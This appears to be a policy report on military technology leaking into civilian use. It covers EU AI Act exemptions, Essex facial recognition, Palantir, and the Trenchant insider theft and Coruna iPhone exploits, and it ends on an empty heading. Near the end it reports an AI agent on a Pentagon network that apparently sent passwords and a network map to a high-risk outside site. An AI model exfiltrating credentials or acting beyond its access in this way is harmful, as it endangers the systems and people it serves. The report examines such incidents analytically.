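The military's tests show whether the equipment can detect and stop drones, which a stadium manager needs to know. But the tests were designed for soldiers, and a drone brought down over an army base usually lands on empty ground, while one brought down over a stadium could land on spectators. The manager therefore also needs to know how the drone comes down and how the equipment affects other radio signals nearby, which the military's tests might not cover.

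### Facial recognition in Essex

Essex Police, in the east of England, used live facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight AI. The Israeli army has reportedly used Corsight's technology in Gaza and the West Bank (Byline Times, 2025). Nothing published shows that Corsight built the software for the army first, so the company may just sell the same product to armies and police. The case is still useful because it is unusually well documented, including what the police checked before and after they began using the software.

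Essex Police's early checks on Corsight's facial recognition algorithm were limited. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force's discrimination assessment relied only on tests of different algorithms, which other forces used. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the assessment under freedom of information law. The force did have some evidence about Corsight's algorithm, as a later assessment, Essex Police (2026), lists a July 2022 study of it by the US Department of Homeland Security, which the supplier had provided during procurement.

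In one of the more serious tests that came afterwards, researchers at Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. It misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were Black. Britain's National Physical Laboratory also found that the system matched Black men most often and white men least, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

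The force last used the system in August 2025 and paused it because of the possible bias. It has since said it has revised its procedures and is ready to start again. Action on Armed Violence's *Corsight's crisis* reports that when the group asked whether officers had met Corsight's staff, the force cited the cost of finding out and its own poor record-keeping.

### Commercial products

There is much less evidence of military AI in products for ordinary businesses. Privacy International's *Investigating dual-use technology* (October 2026) asserts that companies continue to turn military technology into civilian products, but its details about Anduril concern submarines, missiles and army contracts.

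In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) looked at two companies that work on AI projects paid for by the European Defence Fund, the EU's budget for military research. The Spanish company Indra sells its IndraMind platform for both defence and civil infrastructure. The German company HENSOLDT makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to a civilian aircraft's electronics, but says nobody has used them for civilian purposes. Neither company explained what stops knowledge, data and tools from a military project flowing into its civilian products. That is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that any such transfer has happened.

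### Who would notice a return to scope

When a system loses its exemption from the EU's AI Act, the new user must verify that it complies before using it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but they are the best indication of how regulators will interpret the law.

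Most of the Act's rules that would apply to a defence system moved to civilian use are not yet in force. The duties for high-risk systems, such as risk assessment and technical documentation, start on 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, by the compliance software company Modulos. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on police use of live facial recognition in public places. Police may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping a terrorist attack, and normally only with approval from a judge or independent authority. A police force that borrowed an army's face-recognition program for a festival today would be bound by this ban but would not yet need technical documentation.

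It is not clear who would enforce the ban. Different authorities are responsible for different prohibitions, and a year after the bans took effect none had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Nothing in the Act clearly requires an army to tell a regulator that it has lent a system. In the older American cases, the public learned of the cell-site simulators partly from a defendant and of the first Baltimore flights from a journalist. In Essex, campaigners found the weak assessment. A regulator that relies on such reports will usually begin its work after the police have started using the system.

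A military system reused by police or companies would probably come with security approvals, contract specifications and test reports. But it might have no record of where the training pictures came from, and no tests of whether it makes more mistakes with women or with dark-skinned people, because the military customer had not asked for them. The new user would have to get this information from the builder or produce it.

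The Act places its main duties on a system's provider, so liability depends on who counts as the provider. Under Article 25, users become the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act did not apply to the army's program and so never classified it as high-risk. Police who used the program to identify suspects would therefore probably meet the last condition and take on the provider's duties for software they did not make.

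Article 25 also requires the original provider to help the new one, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A defence contractor could avoid this duty by putting such a statement in every manual. It could also argue that it was never a provider, since it sold the system only for an exempt purpose. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Somebody the police wrongly arrested would sue them under ordinary national law, and might struggle to prove that the software was at fault if nobody had documented how it worked.

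### An emergency loan

American forces have already used a military AI system for civilian disaster relief. In autumn 2024, after Hurricane Helene, several states asked for military help, and soldiers used Maven to show closed roads, failed communications and places that supplies had not reached. Maven's usual tasks include targeting, and this was its first use in a hurricane response, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*. It was also Maven's first use on an unclassified network, according to the US Army War College's podcast War Room. Officials said they used public data as far as possible and kept battlefield data out. They declined to give any measures of success.

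If this had happened in Europe, everybody would have noticed, because the officials briefed reporters. The AI Act would still have imposed few requirements, because a map of closed roads is not a high-risk system. The software probably would have become high-risk if it had begun to decide which towns got ambulances first, since the Act puts systems that set priorities for emergency services in that category. Soldiers could make that change in an afternoon by adding one column to a table, without considering its legal effect.

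There is no time to write a technical file during a flood, but armies know in advance which AI systems they are likely to lend. They could have those few reviewed for disaster work beforehand, so that each loan would need only a check that the review covered the intended use.

### A commercial model and a customer's data

A company might learn from a defence ministry's test data that its commercial model misreads photographs taken in fog, train the model on some of those photographs, and release the improved version to everyone. The rule that brings exempt systems back into scope when they are put to civilian use would not apply, because the model was always a civilian product and only the data moved from defence to civilian use.

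If a company trains a public general-purpose model on defence test data, the ordinary rules still apply to that model. The company must publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation, but its contract may forbid it to mention the defence data. A regulator reading a vague summary would not know what was missing. The company would clearly be responsible, but only its own staff and the ministry would know that it had used the data. No public evidence shows that any company has trained a commercial model on the test data it may receive under the Pentagon's 2025 contracts.

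One practical answer is for the defence contract to ban this kind of training or require a record of it that a regulator with security clearance could read.

### One code base for two markets

Palantir, the company behind Maven, also sells a platform called Gotham, which joins separate databases so investigators can search them together. Its early customers were intelligence agencies. Europol, French intelligence, German state police forces and the EU's border agency, Frontex, now use it, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools that Palantir is also developing for British police, which would use AI to analyse mobile phone data.

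The law is clearest when a company sells the same system to both intelligence and civilian customers. The AI Act covers such a system, so Palantir cannot use its intelligence customers to justify having no documentation.

The Centre for Future Generations writes that the AI Act does not apply when these agencies invoke national security. This is right for French intelligence but too broad for the others. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Act covers police work and the activities of Europol and Frontex.

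Software updates are a harder problem because they can carry military features into police products. If a military customer asks for a tool that guesses which people in a database know each other, and the company uses one code base for both products, the same tool may appear in the police version a month later. It may be off by default, but a police administrator may be able to switch it on. Each important change should lead to a new assessment, but only the company's engineers can see where a feature came from. Keeping a log of features that began with an exempt customer would take little effort.

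Other laws can fill part of the gap. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down police powers in Hesse and Hamburg to analyse large amounts of data automatically. Hesse was using a platform based on Gotham. The court ruled on privacy grounds, before the AI Act existed.

### The argument over a European gap

Critics of the exemption think these systems come back under the rules too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that by the time a system enters the civilian market, regulators cannot fully examine how its makers collected the data, how they trained the model or what they assumed. Ajanovic also argued that military systems treat people as potential threats, and that this remains part of their design. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that training data may be secret, biased or collected without consent.

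Defence systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards, which Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify called "de facto mandatory" in a reply that Besliu also quotes. Military AI is therefore examined, but as the stadium example showed, a system can pass a good military test and fail in a crowd. Slijper doubted that one-off checks would be enough for systems that keep changing.

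Another complaint is that nobody tracks the systems that EU money pays for. The defence fund gave 18 million euros to FaRADAI, a project on AI that adapts to battlefields where data is scarce, and 13.5 million to EU-GUARDIAN, a project on handling cyber incidents in military networks. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is for research and development and "does not go further than that". Gambula pointed out that the EU treaties leave defence to the member states, so a central office like the Pentagon's is not possible. That explains why no EU body tracks the systems afterwards, but it does not justify national governments leaving them untracked.

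### Leaks in the other direction

Deborah Cheverton (2025) agrees that the boundary is weak, calling the edges of the exemptions "at best" porous, but she worries about how civilian rules indirectly affect the armed forces. Her paper, *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, was written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and sponsored by the defence AI company PrimerAI. She argues that if governments restrict police use of AI, for instance, suppliers of covert surveillance tools lose customers and the military pays more for each copy. A public register of commercial models could also help an enemy find out what military tools are built on.

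The point about cost restates the case for reuse and is probably correct. But it is a weak argument against limits on police AI, because legislators pass those limits to protect the people police watch, and saving the army money does not reduce the harm to those people. The point about registers is easier to resolve, because a register can include entries that only officials can read, as the EU's already does for some police systems. Cheverton's best proposal is that defence agencies should adopt civilian technical standards wherever they can. This would save the military money and mean that some of the missing documents already existed when a system changed hands.

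In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that governments may start to restrict publications and scientists' travel because armies can so easily adopt civilian research. They propose regulating weapons according to how the systems behave, with AI researchers helping to write the rules.

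### A review at the moment of transfer

One response to these arguments is to require a review whenever a system built for an exempt customer goes to a civilian one. Soldiers could keep using the systems they needed, but a police force could not use one until an independent body had tested it for police work.

The Essex case shows that such a test is practical. The Cambridge researchers used actors, cameras and a watchlist to find that the system treated groups differently, without needing Corsight's training data. They could have done the same work before the first deployment. Ajanovic's objection still applies to anything a test cannot reveal, such as whether the people in the training pictures had consented. Builders would have to keep a basic record of their data from the start, sealed if necessary, so that a reviewer with security clearance could check such things later. This would add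 a duty to military projects, but a small one compared with a full civilian safety review.

The review also needs a trigger. A rule that police may not pay for or accept a military system without a certificate would cover purchases and formal loans, but not features added in updates, which the supplier would have to report. The fake police agency that obtained night-vision goggles shows that how far a certificate can be trusted depends on the official who checks it. A reviewer who has watched the system running where police will use it is much harder to fool.

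## One toolkit traced from a US contractor to spies and thieves

A leaked tool can change hands several times, by a different route each time. In 2025 Google's researchers found a set of iPhone hacking tools called Coruna being used first by a surveillance company's customer, then by suspected Russian spies, and finally by criminals who stole cryptocurrency. That October Peter Williams, who had run a hacking unit at the US defence contractor L3Harris, admitted stealing the unit's exploits and selling them to a Russian broker. Two former L3Harris employees have since said that the same unit built at least part of Coruna. If Williams also sold Coruna, which nobody has proved, most of its path from contractor to criminals is known. The evidence for the separate steps ranges from a guilty plea to guesswork.

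### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

According to Lawfare, Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's counterpart to the NSA, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined a small company called Linchpin Labs. L3Harris bought Linchpin Labs and another company, Azimuth Security, and turned them into a unit called Trenchant. Trenchant finds flaws in software, writes exploits for them and sells these to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Williams became its general manager.

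In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026), Williams admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Trenchant had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies. A release with the same title from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, dates the thefts from April 2022 to August 2025. The sales contracts were worth up to 4 million dollars, of which Williams received 1.3 million.

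The broker also agreed to make regular payments for "follow-on support". It evidently expected to need help with what it had bought, so Williams was selling his skills as well as the files while still working for the same employer.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company put Williams in charge of an internal investigation. According to Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's website, the company dismissed one of Williams's subordinates at the end of the investigation, and prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the worker took the blame. Williams kept stealing and selling tools, even while meeting FBI agents in 2025 to discuss the thefts.

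On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, far longer than former Google engineer Linwei Ding's sentence. The Project Raven defendants avoided prison.

The usual damage figure of $35 million is less reliable than it appears. The Justice Department presents it as a loss that Williams admitted causing. Zetter reports that it began as Williams's own estimate, given to FBI agents, of what only two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution on that basis. In May 2026 the court ordered Williams to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million already ordered. Both the $35 million estimate and the $10 million award concern the companies' lost business, not harm to people whose devices the buyers attacked.

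Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Williams had picked those least likely to do harm. The lawyer also argued that prosecutors could not show Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell the exploits to the Russian government. The argument about knowledge is weak, because the broker advertises the Russian government as a customer. The point about commercial products is fairer, because a private company owned the tools and prosecutors charged Williams with stealing its trade secrets. AliKhan answered that, given the company's customers, the theft "necessarily implicates national security".

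### Naming and punishing the buyer

In court, prosecutors called the buyer "Company 3". CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that details read aloud at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker that advertises online. The US government named the broker on the day of the sentence, when the Treasury imposed sanctions on the company (legally named Matrix), its leader, Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and entities, according to MeriTalk. The State Department acted the same day under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The department later used the same law against Ding's company.

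The Treasury also said that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). No court has tested this accusation, but there is some support for it. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams learned that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the same code, and kept selling to the Russians anyway.

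Sanctions probably have little effect on Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company that pays in cryptocurrency and sells to the Russian state, but they have more on its suppliers. The company had offered rewards for exploits against American software, and an American who takes its money now risks prosecution even if the exploit was not stolen. Brokers can also move abroad. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, also listed Advance Security Solutions, which was formed in 2025 and has addresses in Dubai and Tashkent.

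### Three users of Coruna

A week after the sanctions, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described an iPhone toolkit containing 23 exploits in five complete chains. A chain runs exploits in sequence, each defeating another of the phone's protections, until the attacker controls the device. The chains worked on versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Opening a web page that carried the exploits was enough to trigger the attack, without the owner installing anything or entering a password.

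Google first captured parts of the toolkit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against a few chosen targets. Google did not name the company or the customer, or describe the targets. Customers of such companies usually want to read their targets' messages and track their movements.

In summer 2025, the toolkit turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops, local services and industrial equipment sellers. The attackers sent the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google suspects a Russian espionage group it tracks as UNC6353, and helped Ukraine's computer emergency team clean up the sites.

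At the end of the year Google found the whole toolkit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. The sites urged people to visit on an iPhone and attacked them regardless of their location. The attackers then installed software that looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched notes for phrases such as "bank account". Google attributes these attacks to a financially motivated group in China.

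Each user therefore targeted a wider group of people than the one before. One likely reason is the toolkit's age. In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the flaws that the newest chain depended on, about 13 months before Google first saw Coruna and almost two years before the scam sites appeared. An exploit for a fixed flaw is little use for spying on one careful person, who has probably updated their phone, but it still suits a thief who attacks every visitor to a site, since some will be running old software. Exploits are probably also cheaper once the flaw is fixed, which would explain how a gang could afford this one.

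The criminals seem to have received the break-in code ready-made. Its comments are in native English, while the money-stealing software writes its log messages in Chinese. Google thought a language model might have written some of the Chinese comments. That is the only sign of AI in the case, and it suggests the gang used an ordinary chatbot or coding tool to finish a product somebody else had built.

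### Who built Coruna

Google did not name the toolkit's maker, but the phone security company iVerify did, after studying the toolkit for several weeks. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) attributes it "almost certainly" to a state and "very likely" to the United States, and adds that somebody leaked or stole it and that it was then resold. The box at the top of the same document states without qualification that it was "Built by the United States". iVerify sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming origin, but its count of exploits and chains matches Google's.

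Rocky Cole of iVerify told WIRED that Coruna took millions of dollars to develop and "bears the hallmarks" of modules that others have publicly attributed to the US government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Cole and TechCrunch's interviews with two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools. They said that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. Both spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss their work. Their accounts are better evidence than the code's resemblance to other modules, but outsiders cannot question them, and "in part" leaves open who did the rest.

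Even if the two are right, Coruna might not have been an American government tool. Trenchant grew out of Australian firms and sells to agencies in five countries, any of which might have been the customer.

In 2023 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky discovered a spying campaign, which it called Operation Triangulation, against the iPhones of dozens of its own staff. Russia's security service blamed the NSA. Coruna attacked two of the same flaws, so people quickly connected it to Triangulation. Kaspersky at first objected that this proved little, because details of the flaws had been public for years and other researchers had written their own exploits for them.

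On 26 March 2026 Kaspersky (2026) changed its assessment after analysing the code. Five of Coruna's exploits attack the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. One is an updated version of the exploit from Operation Triangulation, and Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Kaspersky's longer account, *Coruna* (2026), reports that all five share the same source code and that two date from after the discovery of Triangulation.

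Kaspersky still names no country. Its finding supports an American origin only if the Russian accusation against the NSA was correct, and Russia has not published conclusive evidence for that accusation. But the finding makes it hard to believe that a criminal gang wrote Coruna or assembled it from published exploits.

### Did Williams sell it?

No court document or official statement connects Williams to Coruna, and the Justice Department has not identified the exploits that Williams sold. CyberSecPods, in its notes on an interview with iVerify's Matthias Frielingsdorf, calls the connection a "gut feeling". This inference can be partly checked against the dates and the code.

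The dates are consistent with a leak by Williams. Kaspersky found that the code checks for a version of Apple's software released in December 2023, so this copy probably left its builders no earlier than that. Google saw it in February 2025. If the toolkit was leaked, it probably happened within those 14 months, and Williams was stealing from Trenchant throughout that period. The FBI's warning about a foreign broker also came during that time. Operation Zero says it sells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, which would explain how suspected Russian spies got the toolkit.

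The contents are a weaker match. Williams admitted taking eight components and sold them one at a time, whereas Coruna has 23 exploits. Kaspersky concluded that Coruna is a single body of code updated by the same developers, which counts against the possibility that a broker bought the other exploits elsewhere. Williams could still have sold all of Coruna if one of the eight "components" was an entire toolkit. Prosecutors also wrote "at least eight" in places, so he may have taken more.

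Coruna could have got out in other ways. An agency that had bought it lawfully might have diverted it to someone else, or a different insider might have taken it. A target might also have captured it, as Chinese hackers probably did with the NSA's tools. Coruna attacks through web pages, so it sends its code to whoever opens them. Kaspersky collected every component from links that still worked when Google published its findings.

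The criminals who ran the scam sites more likely got the toolkit from somebody with the developers' own files, directly or through intermediaries, than by capturing it from an attack. They once mistakenly deployed the debug version, which programmers use for testing. It still contained internal code names, from which Google learned that the developers called the toolkit Coruna. Somebody who copied the toolkit from an attack would normally get only the finished version.

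Google wrote that how the toolkit spread "is unclear", though it saw signs of an active market in "second hand" exploits. The route is still unclear. Williams is a good suspect, but the case against him rests on opportunity and timing.

### Routes and safeguards

The table sets out each step, how it happened and what ought to have prevented it. A guilty plea counts as proof in court.

| Step | Route | Evidence | Safeguard |
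|---|---|---|---|
| Williams takes exploits from Trenchant | Theft by an insider | Proven in court | Access controls and the internal investigation |
| Williams supplies a Russian broker | Sale | Proven in court; the US government names Operation Zero as the buyer | Trade-secret and export law |
| Operation Zero passes the tools on | Resale | Treasury statement | Sanctions, imposed afterwards |
| Trenchant builds at least part of Coruna | Lawful development | Anonymous former employees | None needed |
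| Coruna leaves its builder | Theft by Williams, or another route | Inferred | Access controls, or conditions on buyers |
| A surveillance company's customer uses it | Unknown, possibly a lawful sale | Use reported by Google | Export licences and checks on customers |
| Suspected Russian spies use it | Probably resale | Use reported by Google; resale inferred | Export law and Apple's repairs |
| Criminals use it to steal | Probably resale, then adaptation | Use reported by Google; resale inferred | Apple's repairs |

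The criminals used Coruna for a new purpose without any owner's consent, unlike the reuse that brought StingRay to American police forces. The surveillance company's customer is the hardest user to classify. If the unnamed company was an authorised supplier, the toolkit had not yet leaked when Google first saw it, but if the company bought a stolen copy, resale had already begun.

Most of these safeguards worked only if people chose to obey them. Trenchant's rule about selling only to certain governments bound the company, but Williams ignored it. Export licensing does not stop a seller who never applies for a licence. The internal investigation might have ended the thefts ten months earlier if Williams, the thief, had not been leading it. According to CyberScoop, neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing. Whether exemption from outside scrutiny makes a contractor's security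 worse is a separate question.

After the tools reached Russia, the most useful protection came from Apple, which had no part in the sale. Anyone who had installed Apple's January 2024 update or a later one was safe from Coruna. The toolkit also stopped running if the owner had switched on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off some features to make an iPhone harder to attack. How Apple learned of the browser flaw it fixed that month is not public; Google notes only that Apple credited no outside researcher. The Justice Department did not say in its announcements about Williams whether anyone warned the makers of the affected software after October 2024, as the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about EternalBlue.

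### Where the comparison with AI stops

Coruna and the exploits that Williams admitted selling are conventional programs, not AI systems. They carry out steps their developers wrote, whereas the EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs what output to produce. Trenchant would not have needed a civilian safety review even if it had sold them to a bank. The case involved no exemption for military AI, so it is not evidence that such an exemption causes leaks or that a review prevents them.

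The case suggests that an insider could sell an AI model too. A developer's senior staff can often access its models legitimately, as Williams could access Trenchant's exploits, and a broker that buys exploits could also buy model weights.

Someone selling a model's weights might need to do it only once. Williams dealt with the broker repeatedly over three years, because exploits are sold one at a time and buyers want help with them. Those dealings gave investigators contracts, payments and repeated thefts to find. But a large model takes much longer to copy than an exploit, so the company has a better chance of catching the thief during the theft.

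## Does exemption from safety review weaken security?

The Trenchant case leaves open whether excusing a system from civilian safety review makes it easier to steal. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Exemption removes an outside reviewer.
2. The reviewer would have checked how well the system was protected against theft.
3. Nothing equivalent takes the reviewer's place.
4. Worse protection makes leaks more likely.

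All four premises have to hold for the same system, and one that is true of a small European arms company may be false of OpenAI.

### How much outside review a supplier escapes

Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. An exempt supplier therefore mainly avoids paperwork and the chance that a national regulator will ask to see it. The paperwork can still improve security, because an engineer who has to document how a system resists attack may notice weaknesses in its defences.

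If ending the exemption led regulators to examine one in ten exempt systems, and one in five of those proved to have a serious security flaw that military checks had missed, the change would expose such flaws in 2 per cent of exempt systems. Nobody knows the real figures, but they would have to be much higher for the exemption to explain many leaks.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models face a stronger reviewer, the European Commission. It can demand information from them, test the models itself and, since August 2026, fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer that sells to the public as well as to the military still has legal duties for its public model. If the same staff store the military version on the same servers, much of the protection for the public model also covers the military one.

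Exemption removes even less safety review for American companies, because the United States has no general federal AI law. The White House rules that excuse national security systems apply to agencies rather than suppliers, and mostly concern harm to the people an AI system affects. So the premise that exemption removes safety review holds best for European companies that sell only to armies.

### What civilian laws require on theft

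Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must guard against tampering with training data, inputs crafted to fool the system, and "confidentiality attacks", such as extracting private data from a model through its answers. A reviewer applying Article 15 to a hiring tool would check whether an applicant could trick it into ranking them first, but would have little reason to check which employees can copy the model file.

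Article 55 is much more relevant. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Recital 115 mentions theft and accidental leaks, and suggests measures such as controlling access to the weights.

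The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories must decide which attackers, including insiders, their defences should stop, and must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. The security commitment does not cover models less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is sensible for a chatbot but would be a poor rule for a narrow military model with no free equivalent.

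California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, but a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation. Companies must also report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model.

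Civilian reviewers would therefore rarely ask about theft except for the largest general-purpose models. Most systems that companies build only for armies are narrow, such as programs that pick out vehicles in drone video. The largest models that armies use usually have public versions, whose developers already have duties to guard against theft. Exemption would remove a real check on theft only if a developer trained a very powerful general-purpose model and sold it exclusively to the military, and there is no well-known example of that.

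### The rules that still bind American contractors

Contractors exempt from AI law are still bound by military security rules, which are older and focus much more on preventing theft. The main rules each protect something different.

| Rule | What it protects | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| National Industrial Security Program rules | Classified information held by contractors | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
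| Cybersecurity clause in defence contracts | Sensitive unclassified information | Mostly the contractor itself |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | The same unclassified information | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | AI systems, including their weights | Left to the Pentagon to decide |

A company that handles classified information needs a clearance for its premises as well as for its staff. It must monitor what people do on its classified computers, report losses and suspicious contacts, and run a programme to detect insiders who might leak. Government inspectors visit, and staff leave their phones outside the rooms where they do classified work.

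Sensitive but unclassified information, such as maintenance manuals or technical drawings, gets lighter protection. Contractors that hold it must follow 110 requirements in a standard called NIST SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. For years, they could tell the Pentagon that they complied without proving it. The Pentagon created a certification programme, CMMC, because it no longer trusted those assurances.

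The first phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme began in November 2025 and let the department demand self-assessments from contractors. The second phase would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an independent firm from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported that self-assessments would continue without the planned certificates. Officials feared that the cost would drive companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimated cost to small businesses of more than 7 billion dollars.

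Contractors must still protect the information during the pause, according to Alspach (2026) in *CMMC*, which quotes the head of one technology firm as saying that companies wrongly think they "don't have to do it anymore". The department can also still send its own assessors. *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review of the programme by September. More than half supported the pause, but this is a poor measure of whether it was wise, because most respondents were companies that would have paid for the certificates.

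Universities that do defence research also wanted more flexibility, according to Cummings (2026) in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, but Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. In late October the task force reviewing the programme set out some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Many contractors have carried on regardless. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* cites a survey in which most respondents already had the certificate or were still working towards it. Redspin, which produced the survey, assesses contractors commercially, and companies that answer a cybersecurity survey are probably keener than average.

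For AI, the main weakness of these rules is their limited scope. They cover information that belongs to the government or that a company creates for it under contract. If a company trained a commercial model with its own money, the weights are normally neither. The copy on a classified network is inside a guarded building, but the developer can keep the original on its own servers, where neither the clearance rules nor the certification applies. If a developer tuned the model on secret reports, the new version would be classified and the rules would cover it.

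Congress tried to close this gap in the defence act for the 2026 financial year, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for companies that develop, store or host AI for it, and to add them to its purchasing rules. The requirements must cover insiders, tampering and theft, and the section's definition of AI technology includes model weights. Section 1512 orders a policy on the security of the department's own AI systems. Lawmakers pointed the department towards existing schemes such as CMMC as a base, but seven months later the department froze the part of CMMC that involved outside assessors.

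Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. These measures could work well, but outsiders cannot see them and so cannot count them as a replacement for a reviewer.

### What happens when somebody tests the defences

In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review of tests that Pentagon specialists had carried out between 2012 and 2017. The testers found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. In one case, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. In another, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Many officials running the programmes believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

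These were the worst examples, and the auditors could not name the weapons or give a rate of failure. The Pentagon's own testers found the flaws, which is evidence against the claim that military systems have no reviewer. The problem was that flaws then went unfixed. In one programme, engineers had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment. A civilian or military reviewer who can report flaws but cannot delay the weapon may not improve security much.

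Contractors have had fewer such tests. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed five of its audits from 2018 to 2023 and found that officials had repeatedly failed to check whether companies followed the cybersecurity rules in their contracts. The audits found weak passwords and accounts protected only by a password. Even a breach of an unclassified network can be serious. In early 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of material on submarine warfare from a US Navy contractor, The Washington Post reported.

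A contractor's assessment of its own security can differ widely from an outsider's. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, gave itself a score of 104 on the NIST standard, which has a scale from minus 203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142. The company did not correct the figure it had given the Pentagon until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and it settled the case in 2025 for 4.6 million dollars. One case cannot show how common such gaps are. The missing check here was an outside security assessor, which the suspended phase of CMMC would have required of many contractors.

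A more recent case involved an AI agent. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, recounts a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture gave login details for a Pentagon system to an agent running on a personal Claude account, so that it could write code and set up servers. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which held sensitive unclassified information. The agent ran there for two months and, in the course of its work, appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that a US standards agency had flagged as high-risk.

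According to WIRED's sources, Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, despite the 72-hour rule. Accenture told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations "to be without merit", but did not say who had carried it out. If the account is right, the written rules were adequate, but one person bypassed them and the employer was responsible for telling the customer. A civilian safety review would have changed little, because Claude is a commercial product already subject to civilian rules. The case is also the reverse of a military model leaking to civilian users, because a civilian system exposed a military one.

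### The Cloud One breach

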